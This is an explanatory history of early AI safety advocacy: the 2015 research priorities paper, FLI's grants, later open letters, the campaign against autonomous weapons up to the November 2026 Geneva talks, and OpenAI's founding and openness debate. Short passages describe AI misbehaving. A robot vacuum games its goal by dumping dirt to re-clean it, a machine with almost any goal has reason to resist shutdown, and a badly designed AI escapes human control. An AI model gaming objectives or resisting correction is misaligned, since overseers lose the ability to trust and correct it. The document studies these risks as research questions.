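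Validity is the question "Did I build the right system?" A proof gives no protection if the assumptions φ are false in the real world or if ψ is the wrong requirement. The paper's example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again. This meets the requirement but leaves the floor dirty, so the designer should have asked for a clean floor instead. No proof can detect this kind of mistake, because "desirable" has no formal definition to check the requirement against.

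Security means keeping outsiders from manipulating the system. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" recommended combining hardware and software designs that would make flaws like Heartbleed, a bug in internet encryption software discovered in 2014, much rarer. The last problem, control, is summarised by the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?" For example, a car that drives itself part of the time must be able to return control to a person who may not have been watching the road.

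The long-term part covers the same four problems in far more capable machines. Verification becomes harder when a system can rewrite itself. To approve a new version, the system would have to show that the new version reasons soundly. If both versions use the same logic, it would in effect have to prove its own logic sound, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules this out for any consistent formal system of sufficient strength. MIRI was working on ways around this obstacle.

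Validity is difficult because nobody can write down everything people value. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" compares the task to turning an entire body of law into a formula, when law depends on judges who apply it flexibly and already share its background values. The paper suggests inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system watches a person's behaviour and works out which preferences would make it sensible. Long-term security includes building "containers" for systems that might misbehave. The goal of control is a *corrigible* system, one that does not resist correction or shutdown. This responds directly to Bostrom's argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running.

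Using the same headings twice implies that the danger from superintelligence is an extension of ordinary engineering problems. The argument is strong for validity, since the vacuum cleaner and Bostrom's machine that computes pi both pursue a badly chosen goal exactly. It is weaker for control, because vacuum cleaners in 2015 did not resist being switched off, and work on such machines might reveal little about ones that would.

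"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" compared the research to home insurance, which makes sense even though a fire is improbable. It did not claim that very capable AI was likely soon. The comparison is flawed because an insurer is fairly certain to pay once the house has burnt down, while research on machines that do not yet exist may turn out to be useless. The paper also rejected the label "anti-AI", which some critics had already applied to its agenda.

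### Musk's gift and the first grants

Musk announced on 15 January that he would give FLI 10 million dollars for research. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) quotes him as saying, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." The letter does not contain the phrase "AI safety", and Musk had been worried for months before he read it. But it showed him a group of academics who might use the money. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical research, and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics.

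FLI invited applications and received nearly 300. On 1 July it announced 37 winning projects and about 7 million dollars in grants (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Musk's share of this round was capped at 6 million dollars, paid out evenly over three years. This made one-year projects hard to fund, since they would use up the first year's money and leave the rest unspent. Open Philanthropy, then a joint project of the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, added 1,186,000 dollars, partly to solve this problem. About 4 million dollars of Musk's gift remained for later rounds.

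The projects covered most of the same topics as the priorities paper. Three teams worked on systems that learn what people want by observing them. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University studied how an AI could explain its decisions to people, and Thomas Dietterich, the AAAI president, studied how a learning system could recognise situations its designers had not anticipated. Michael Webb of Stanford studied the economic effects of AI. Heather Roff, who had spoken in San Juan, received $136,000 to study human control of AI weapons, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

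One of the largest awards, 1.5 million dollars, went to a new policy research centre that Bostrom would lead with colleagues at Oxford and Cambridge. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) announced the award as one million pounds to FHI and CSER, and predicted that FHI would become the world's largest institute of its kind. MIRI received 300,000 dollars directly.

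Much of the money therefore went to people who were already involved. Several of the winners had attended the conference and signed the letter, among them Russell, Dietterich and Francesca Rossi, another member of the organising committee. Russell and Rossi also sat on FLI's scientific advisory board. Some overlap was hard to avoid in such a new field, and Open Philanthropy, whose representatives attended the final review meeting, was satisfied that the panel had judged proposals on their quality. However, Open Philanthropy had helped fund the round, and FLI staff reviewed its account before publication.

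Open Philanthropy found fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's information had led it to expect. The schedule was tight, and FLI, still run by volunteers, had told finalists that requests for less than 100,000 dollars stood a better chance. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning. In hindsight this was the most serious gap, because deep learning produced nearly all the powerful AI systems of the following decade. Open Philanthropy considered the grant's largest risk to be that the funded research might not help.

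The sums were small, less than a fiftieth of DeepMind's reported purchase price, but they mattered because so little alignment research had been funded before. By MIRI's count, fewer than five people had worked full-time on alignment in mid-2014, and Open Philanthropy described the round as the first that explicitly set out to fund mainstream academic research on the subject. The research the letter called for received its first grants within six months.

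### From a research agenda to prohibition

Scientists had used open letters before, most famously against nuclear weapons. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955, named after Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, had 11 signatories, ten of them Nobel laureates. It led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists and officials discussed disarmament, but Vignard (2018) writes in *Manifestos and open letters* that many people would say it had a limited effect on disarmament. Vignard was writing about the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which researchers had addressed in a 2017 letter. She argued that officials may dismiss warnings sent from afar as advocacy, and that scientists would contribute more by attending the talks and explaining what the technology can and cannot do.

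This criticism largely does not apply to the research letter of January 2015, which came with a technical agenda and whose signatories asked their own profession to act. FLI's next letter, in July 2015, already called for a ban, though only on certain weapons. The later letters on AI in general called for more from companies and governments, and the original coalition did not stay together.

In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, FLI published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It described an "out-of-control race" between laboratories and asked them all to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Bengio, Stuart Russell and Musk signed again. LeCun and Yudkowsky had both signed the 2015 letter, which made a vaguer request, but did not sign this one. LeCun rejected the idea of a pause, while Yudkowsky thought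 the letter asked for far too little. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk founded his own AI company that year.

Nineteen past, present and incoming presidents of AAAI responded with a letter much closer to the 2015 letter. They listed benefits alongside risks such as error, bias and loss of privacy, and asked for research and cooperation. At least seven of them had signed the 2015 letter, including Horvitz, Selman and Dietterich. The moderate position of 2015 still had supporters in the profession, but FLI no longer advocated it.

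In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published its one-sentence statement on extinction. Legg and Ilya Sutskever, who had both signed the 2015 letter, signed it. So did Hassabis and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as Crypto Craft's *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI* records, although neither had signed the call for a pause. The 22-word statement named the worst danger but made no specific request, unlike the 2015 letter, which had made a practical request without naming the danger. The head of an AI company could therefore sign the new statement and carry on as before. A critic quoted by Goudarzi (2023) accused the companies of shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from present practices such as data theft and the spread of bias.

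The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence was much harder for a company to accept. More than 700 people had signed it at its release, according to CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*. They included Hinton and Bengio, but also Prince Harry and the retired admiral Mike Mullen, once the highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces. Tegmark said, according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*, "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds."

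Some 2026 declarations were closer to the older model of statements by eminent scientists and scholars. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) describes one from Rome in which Nobel laureates and other experts asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear weapons operations. Stuart Russell signed another, published by The Elders, a group of former world leaders. Alondra Nelson and Lucy Suchman, scholars who study the effects of technology on society, also signed it.

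FLI moved further towards a political coalition. In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met privately at a hotel in New Orleans. Attack of the Fanboy, citing The Verge, reported that they did not know who else was coming until they arrived. As in San Juan, a public text followed the private meeting, but union representatives and conservative commentators had replaced the laboratory heads.

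*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles under five headings. It repeats the demand for a prohibition on superintelligence and adds rules on child protection, monopolies and legal liability, including criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. By 5 December 2026 it had 908 individual signatories and the support of 313 organisations. Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Suleyman, who had helped to organise the San Juan meeting and now runs Microsoft's AI division.

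## The campaign to ban autonomous weapons

The most specific demand that AI researchers made in these years was for a treaty against autonomous weapons. Human-rights and disarmament groups had campaigned for one since 2013, and between 2015 and 2018 researchers supported them with two open letters, a film, a boycott and a pledge. In November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to two more years of talks on the subject.

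### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. Russell (2022) compares it to a chess program. People write the program and start it, but they do not choose its moves, because it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen. Similarly, a soldier may launch an autonomous weapon, but the weapon selects its target from camera images that the soldier cannot foresee at launch. The weapon does not need to be conscious or malicious to do this.

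The definition excludes several weapons that people often confuse with autonomous ones. A remotely piloted drone has a pilot on the ground who decides when it fires. A cruise missile steers itself, but to a target that a person has chosen. Some anti-missile systems fire without human approval, but campaigners generally accept them because they destroy missiles and do not attack people. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives a typical example of what campaigners want to ban, an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria.

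Campaigners usually ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons, but states have not agreed on what the phrase means. An officer who approves a list of 100 targets in a minute has some control over the attack, but many people would not call it meaningful.

### The CCW and its consensus rule

The main forum for debate on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty from the early 1980s on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. States can add protocols to the convention, and each of the existing five covers a particular kind of weapon. Campaigners often cite the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, because states adopted it before any army had used such lasers widely.

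The CCW's members, 128 of them by 2026, decide by consensus, so a single government can block any decision, including whether to start negotiations and whether to adopt the resulting protocol. An adopted protocol binds only the states that accept it. Conn (2018), in *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*, quotes the disarmament campaigner Ray Acheson, who wrote after the November 2017 meeting that the vast majority of states were ready to act but could not "because a minority opposes it".

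A treaty on autonomous weapons would achieve little without the countries most able to build them, and the consensus rule gives those countries a reason to join the negotiations. But it also allows them to negotiate for years without agreeing to anything.

### How AI researchers joined the campaign

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in early 2013 as a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Its members include Human Rights Watch, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics. In late 2013 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to consider autonomous weapons. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) credits AI researchers with important roles in persuading arms-control groups to take up the issue and in setting up the UN talks. Belfield worked at the Centre for the Study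 of Existential Risk (CSER), so this is a friendly account.

Russell's recollection suggests that the groups sought out the researchers at least as much as the reverse. In February 2013 he received an email from Human Rights Watch, whose Northern California committee he belonged to, asking him to support a campaign against killer robots. The organisation raised the possibility that robots would shoot children playing with toy guns, and argued that machines lack the compassion that sometimes stops soldiers from killing civilians. Russell was puzzled at first. In his reply he suggested starting with a professional code for computer scientists, with a rule such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans". He did not propose a treaty, although he had spent more than a decade on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty. Five years later, researchers returned to something close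 to his idea of a professional code.

The campaigners first based their case on the rule in the laws of war that armies must distinguish civilians from combatants. Russell came to think that the focus on accidental killings was a strategic mistake. American and British delegates could reply that automated targeting might be more accurate than soldiers and so protect civilians, and this reply becomes stronger as recognition software improves. But it is based on the assumption that armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use drones now. If more groups used them, more often and against different targets, civilian deaths could rise even if each weapon made fewer mistakes.

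In 2015 the CCW invited Russell to speak in Geneva as an AI expert. Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace Prize winners had said that autonomous weapons could be 20 to 30 years away. Roboticists Russell knew said "18 months, tops". All the components already existed, including small aircraft, software that tracked people on video and explosives light enough for a drone to carry. In one respect a weapon is easier to build than a driverless car, because a car must almost never fail, while an army could accept a weapon that works 80% of the time and send three.

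Russell appealed to the delegates' national interest. A quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill a person at close range. He imagined a shipping container holding a million of them. With remotely piloted drones, the number of trained operators limits the size of an attack. Autonomy removes that limit, so a few people could launch the whole million at once. He concluded that such weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction and threaten powerful countries too. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the speech, but the Americans and British did not. Russell suspects they wanted to keep their military lead over any enemy that developed AI weapons.

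### The researchers' letter of July 2015

After Geneva, the researchers who wanted a treaty decided they needed more than presentations. Russell had the idea for an open letter, according to GBH (2015), a public broadcaster in Boston. FLI hosted the letter, and Russell and Walsh announced it on 28 July 2015 in Buenos Aires at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's largest meetings.

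The signatories expected autonomous weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades". They argued that if any major military power pressed ahead, an arms race would be virtually inevitable and the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons would not need expensive materials that are hard to obtain, so every significant army could mass-produce them. The weapons would then reach the black market, where terrorists, dictators and warlords could buy them. The signatories also had a professional interest, since they feared that AI weapons would turn the public against AI in general. They asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

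The word "offensive" allows missile defence, but it is hard to apply to a small armed drone, because the same drone can guard a base or attack a village. The signatories asked states for a treaty but did not promise to refuse military work themselves.

Signatures on FLI's letter rose quickly. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 other people on 29 July. A later copy from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from researchers. By 2022 Russell counted 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others, and in May 2026 FLI's website listed a total of 34,378. Most signatories were not AI specialists. The specialists who signed included Hassabis and at least 14 current or past presidents of AI and robotics societies.

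Critics immediately doubted that a ban would work. Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots* reported the argument of Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, that a ban would mean nothing to people who wanted to build such weapons. Another critic, Sam Wallace, thought it as unrealistic as giving up nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War. In a reply reproduced in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Why we really should ban autonomous weapons*, the letter's supporters said that they wanted a treaty, not unilateral disarmament, and that treaties had limited nuclear weapons even during the Cold War. This answers Wallace better than Ackerman, because terrorists do not sign treaties, though a ban could still make it harder for them to get such weapons by preventing their mass production.

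The letter drew worldwide coverage, and even the *Financial Times* supported a ban. *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016) records that CCW members had held three informal expert meetings by October 2016. That December they agreed to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The letter may have helped, but the talks had begun before it, and the new group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

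### The company founders' letter of August 2017

The Asilomar principles, a list of norms drawn up at an FLI conference in January 2017, included one against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The next letter came from founders of robotics and AI companies. IEEE Spectrum counted 116 signatories from 26 countries, including Musk, Hassabis, Suleyman, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of Chinese and Russian robotics firms. Walsh released the letter as his conference opened in Melbourne, at about the time the UN's new expert group was due to meet for the first time, on 21 August 2017. The UN had cancelled that meeting because a few states had not paid their contributions.

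In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), company founders wrote that they felt "especially responsible" because others could turn their companies' technology into weapons. They welcomed the expert group, offered it technical advice and regretted the cancelled meeting. Their central request was that governments "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

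The letter does not contain the word "ban", though FLI used it in the headline of its press release, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (Conn, 2017), and many newspapers repeated it. Fortune (2017) was one of the few outlets to notice that the letter was "more circumspect" than the release. Many of the founders probably wanted a ban, and several had signed the 2015 letter. But the new letter committed them to less than the researchers had asked for two years earlier, and it placed no limit on what their own companies could sell.

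The expert group finally met in November 2017. Members discussed definitions and possible rules, and ended the meeting without deciding to negotiate.

### "Slaughterbots" and the dispute in IEEE Spectrum

Russell thought that the *Terminator* films had badly harmed the campaign. News outlets illustrated stories about autonomous weapons with humanoid robots, so readers took the subject for science fiction or thought the danger was a computer that hated people. To show the weapon he had described in Geneva, Russell made a short film, "Slaughterbots", with the effects company Space Digital and funding from FLI. In one strand, the head of an arms company demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. In the other, swarms of these drones kill members of the US Congress and university students, and nobody knows who sent them.

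The film premiered at the CCW meeting in November 2017. Russell recalls that the Russian ambassador asked angrily why they were discussing science fiction, since such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the film's sales presentation was real. The film had over 2 million views by late December and, according to *Drone Swarms*, a study in the US government's publications archive, more than 70 million by the end of 2018.

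The best-informed critic was Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. From 2009 to 2012 he had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. In an article for IEEE Spectrum, excerpted in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda that "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He agreed that engineers could build the drone. His objections, quoted at length in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), concerned four assumptions about what would happen next:

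- Governments would mass-produce small lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- No effective defence against them would exist.
- Governments could not keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks.

Scharre considered these assumptions questionable at best and some of them "completely fanciful". The US government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam and hack small drones, and he thought even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He also argued that a ban could not prevent crude attacks, because hobby drones and free software were already so common that terrorists could combine them, just as they could drive cars into crowds.

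Russell, Tegmark, Aguirre and FLI's Ariel Conn replied in the same magazine in January 2018. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post, reproduces long extracts from their reply. They answered the point about mass production by citing the Switchblade, a small American attack drone that manufacturers were already producing in quantity. It still needed an operator and a radio link, but a Pentagon programme aimed to let groups of drones work with little radio contact. In 2016 three US fighter jets had released 103 tiny unarmed drones that flew as a swarm. Russell and his colleagues expected an arms race to make such weapons smaller and much cheaper.

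On defence, they cited the German bombing of Britain in 1940 and 1941. No country could have had a stronger motive to stop bombers, yet after 40,000 bomber flights against major cities, British countermeasures were at most 1.5% effective. On terrorists, they estimated that an autonomous micro-drone would cost less than an AK-47 rifle. The armed group ISIS had a budget of about 2 billion dollars in 2015, enough to buy two million drones at 1,000 dollars each if it had found a seller and spent its whole budget on them.

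The reply is strongest on numbers. Chicken wire can protect a window but not a crowd in a street, and a defence that stops 99 drones out of 100 still lets through 10,000 from a container of a million. The wartime example is weaker evidence. It shows that a motive does not guarantee a quick defence, but the British improved, and by late August 1944 they were destroying most of the flying bombs Germany sent over. The ISIS calculation depends on a black market in mass-produced drones, an assumption that Scharre disputed.

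In a second article, excerpted by CNAS (2018), Scharre observed that people who agree on what a technology can do may still disagree about how it will develop, because they have different expectations of how governments and institutions will react. His dispute with Russell's group was of this kind. Scharre expected states to build defences and guard their best weapons, while Russell's group expected competition to drive production faster than defences could follow. A writer for Lawfare, a website on national-security law, accepted part of each side's case, agreeing with Russell that small killer drones would be cheap to make and hard to stop but fearing that they were inevitable.

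Later events proved the Russian ambassador's forecast badly wrong. A Turkish company had unveiled an attack drone, the Kargu, earlier in 2017. A 2021 UN report described the use of Kargus against retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, although specialists dispute whether the drones chose their own targets. Choussat (2026) finds that most of the technology for a real slaughterbot now exists, including fist-sized airframes, and that defences against drones have serious limits. But as of November 2026, nobody had used a swarm to kill on the scale shown in the film.

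### Could anyone verify a ban?

People who share Russell's fears can still doubt that inspectors could enforce a treaty. Inspectors can count missiles and measure how far a plant has enriched uranium, but the difference between a legal drone and an illegal one may lie only in the software. Two drones may have the same camera, motors and explosive, even if only one needs a person's permission to fire. The owner could remove the permission step after the inspectors left. Watching the drone in battle would not help much either, since nobody on the ground can tell whether a distant operator pressed a button. The 2015 letter unintentionally strengthened this objection by saying that the weapons need no rare materials, since inspectors would then have none to trace.

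Supporters of a ban cite the treaty against biological weapons, which most countries have kept to even though it has no inspection system. Russell attributes part of the success of such bans to their moral simplicity. He also stresses self-interest. President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, because he had become convinced that their spread would make the United States less secure.

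Sceptics can cite the same history, because the Soviet Union signed the biological weapons treaty and then ran a huge secret programme. A ban without inspections also works best for weapons that armies do not much want. Biological weapons are slow and hard to aim, so generals lost little by giving them up, whereas drones have become central to the war in Ukraine.

One possible answer is to base a ban on something inspectors can measure without reading a weapon's code, such as its weight. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they discussed a minimum weight and explosive charge. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states gave up exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. A similar limit would rule out swarms of tiny drones but allow autonomous tanks and submarines. Russell thought such a deal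 better than nothing, but he worried that it would concede that machines may be allowed to decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons.

### The KAIST boycott

The campaign's quickest result of these years came from a dispute with KAIST, South Korea's leading research university for science and technology. On 20 February 2018 KAIST opened a Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Korea Times reported that the centre was "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Other local reports, summarised by Fortune (2018), mentioned AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year.

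These reports were more alarming because the partner, the Hanwha group, made cluster munitions, which more than 100 countries, though not South Korea, had agreed to ban. Norway had excluded Hanwha from its state investment fund for that reason. In early March, Walsh began asking KAIST what the centre would do. He received no answer, so he organised a letter to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin.

More than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Selman, signed the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), threatening to boycott all work with any part of the university. They would not visit KAIST, receive visitors from it or contribute to its research until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

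The letter became public on 4 April, and Shin responded immediately. He told Times Higher Education (*Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*, 2018) that he was saddened by the threat and that KAIST had no intention of working on lethal autonomous weapons. He said the centre would develop algorithms for logistics, unmanned navigation and pilot training. He promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", and repeated the letter's phrase about meaningful human control. Walsh was not fully satisfied, because he had heard of four autonomous weapons projects at the centre, including a submarine. Even so, he and his co-signatories, by then 56, ended the boycott on 9 April, the day the CCW's expert group began its next meeting in Geneva.

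Several differences explain why the researchers succeeded within five days in Korea but not in five years at the UN. In Korea they had to persuade only one man, who could answer without anyone else's permission. They also threatened to withdraw their own collaboration, which a university needs if it wants a world reputation but a defence ministry can manage without. Belfield argues more generally that AI researchers had unusual bargaining power because their skills were scarce and in high demand. He also thinks that they had a fairly united professional culture, without which a boycott fails.

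The other reason is that the demand required very little of KAIST. Shin did not have to close the centre, end the partnership with Hanwha or cancel any project he had acknowledged. If his denial was true, the boycott corrected a misleading impression but did not stop a weapon. If it was false, the researchers had no way to find out, because they had not asked for inspections. The affair is good evidence that scientists can quickly obtain a public promise from an institution that depends on them, but much weaker evidence that they can stop a military programme.

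### From a demand to a pledge

On 18 July 2018 Tegmark announced the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Stockholm. The researchers and companies that signed it still called for international laws against lethal autonomous weapons. Since no such laws existed, they pledged to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons.

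*AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018) reported that over 160 organisations and 2,400 individuals signed the pledge at its launch. Scientific American's *Don't Let Robots Pull the Trigger* later gave 244 organisations and 3,187 individuals, and the total on FLI's page was 5,218 in August 2026. Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, weeks after employee protests led Google to say it would not renew its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage.

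The demand changed over three years. In 2015 the signatories asked governments for a ban, and in 2017 the founders asked them in vaguer terms for protection. The KAIST letter put pressure on a fellow institution, and the pledge bound the people who signed it. Tegmark described the pledge as "shifting from talk to action" and implementing a policy that politicians had failed to adopt. The pledge was close to the professional code that Russell had suggested in 2013.

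A pledge needs nobody else's consent, so no government could veto it. But it applies only to those willing to sign, and many of them, such as the university departments and makers of warehouse robots, would probably never have built autonomous weapons. It has no inspectors or penalties. A signatory also would not clearly break the pledge by publishing a method for tracking people on video, even if an arms company could then use it. If Belfield is right about scarce talent, the refusals would have slowed weapons work somewhat in 2018, but they would matter less once armies and arms companies could train their own specialists or use freely available models.

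### The Geneva talks to November 2026

Support for a ban grew in Geneva, but countries did not agree on one. By April 2018, 26 countries had endorsed some kind of ban, including China, which wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons and not their development. In August the expert group considered negotiating a ban, issuing a political declaration or continuing to talk. Kumar (2018), in *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter*, blamed "a small handful of countries" for the decision to keep talking. Another attempt failed in 2021, when the United States proposed a non-binding code of conduct.

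UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by 2026, and the CCW's Seventh Review Conference that November was the last good opportunity to reach one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. The Campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Russia opposed any mandate to negotiate and argued that existing law already covered these weapons. On the first day it blocked the agenda, and delegates had to continue informally. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules.

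Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced how the wording changed on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the sequence shows how a veto works. To win over Russia and the United States, the majority first gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

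The expert group now has until 2028 to draw up an instrument. States will then decide whether to make it binding, which will also require consensus. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a significant step forward. Tegmark was scathing, saying "States have agreed it is sufficient to just talk about the issue", as quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

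Countries that want a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly can adopt one by majority vote, as it did with the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 after consensus talks had failed. A group of willing states could also negotiate its own, as one did for landmines in 1997. Either way, the treaty would not bind a country that refused to join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left it because they fear a Russian attack. A treaty without the main military powers might still make autonomous weapons less respectable and discourage some companies from making them, as the signatories of the 2018 pledge had hoped their pledge would.

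## OpenAI from its founding to its 2018 charter

Campaigners against autonomous weapons wanted governments to prohibit one use of AI. The founders of OpenAI thought nobody could stop AI development as a whole, so they decided to build AI themselves and spread the benefits. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, suggested this to Musk in an email of 25 May 2015. He wrote that if someone was going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first".

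The email became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. His lawyers filed many of the founders' messages as court exhibits, and OpenAI published others, with its own commentary, in March and December of that year. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* is an online compilation of both sets. Each side had reason to choose messages that helped its case.

### The founding announcement

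OpenAI (2015) announced the laboratory on 11 December, with Altman and Musk as co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever, a member of the Toronto team that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was research director. Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer, and Bengio was among the advisers. OpenAI was a non-profit with no shareholders to pay, and its founders argued this would leave it free to pursue the best outcome for everyone.

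OpenAI's founders said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. Writing for FLI on the day of the announcement, Conn (2015) reproduced the press release in *OpenAI Announced*. In that copy, the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website lacks "safely".

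In the announcement, OpenAI said that its donors had committed 1 billion dollars, and that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years. Altman and Brockman had first planned to raise 100 million. Musk told them that this would sound hopeless beside the spending of Google and Facebook, and proposed announcing a billion. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide", he wrote. In a post of 5 March 2024 answering his lawsuit, OpenAI (2024) reported that the non-profit had received less than 45 million dollars from Musk and more than 90 million from other donors, including Open Philanthropy, which together make up around 13% of the announced sum.

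### The argument over openness

The founders wanted to share their work mainly because they feared that one company, above all Google with DeepMind, would reach AGI first and control it alone. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which the journalist Steven Levy asked whether OpenAI would be helping a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, just as most people are good and together contain the bad ones. He was more worried about a single AI far more powerful than anything else, with nothing to counteract it. He also promised, "Anything the group develops will be available to everyone".

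Scott Alexander, who wrote the Slate Star Codex essay six days after the launch, thought Dr. Evil was the wrong villain to worry about. He described a race between Dr. Good, who knows that a badly designed AI could escape human control and will test it for as long as necessary, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Testing takes time, so Dr. Amoral wins if both start level. Dr. Good needs a head start to win, and might get one if the best researchers join the careful side. But if Dr. Good publishes every discovery, Dr. Amoral can download the work, skip the tests and switch the machine on, so the most careless developer sets the pace for everyone.

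Bostrom examined the same problem in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. If the controls for an advanced AI take six months to build and test, and this work can begin only when the rest of the system is finished, a laboratory with a one-year lead can do the work and still be first. But if its rivals have the same algorithms, its lead may shrink to a few weeks, and a six-month pause would let one of them finish first. Safety measures that make a system slower pose the same difficulty. Having more laboratories near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for all of them to agree to wait.

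This argument assumes that control is difficult, since otherwise Dr. Good would need no extra time. It also assumes that progress near the end is so fast that nobody has time to correct the first flawed system. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's approach makes the most sense if AI improves slowly and many similar systems exist side by side. The argument also assumes that the careful team is ahead, but OpenAI had no lead to lose in 2015, and its papers could help others catch up with Google. Some critics saw this as the problem. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI had made DeepMind more dangerous by giving it a close competitor, and that by sharing results it was making it easier for less careful competitors to appear.

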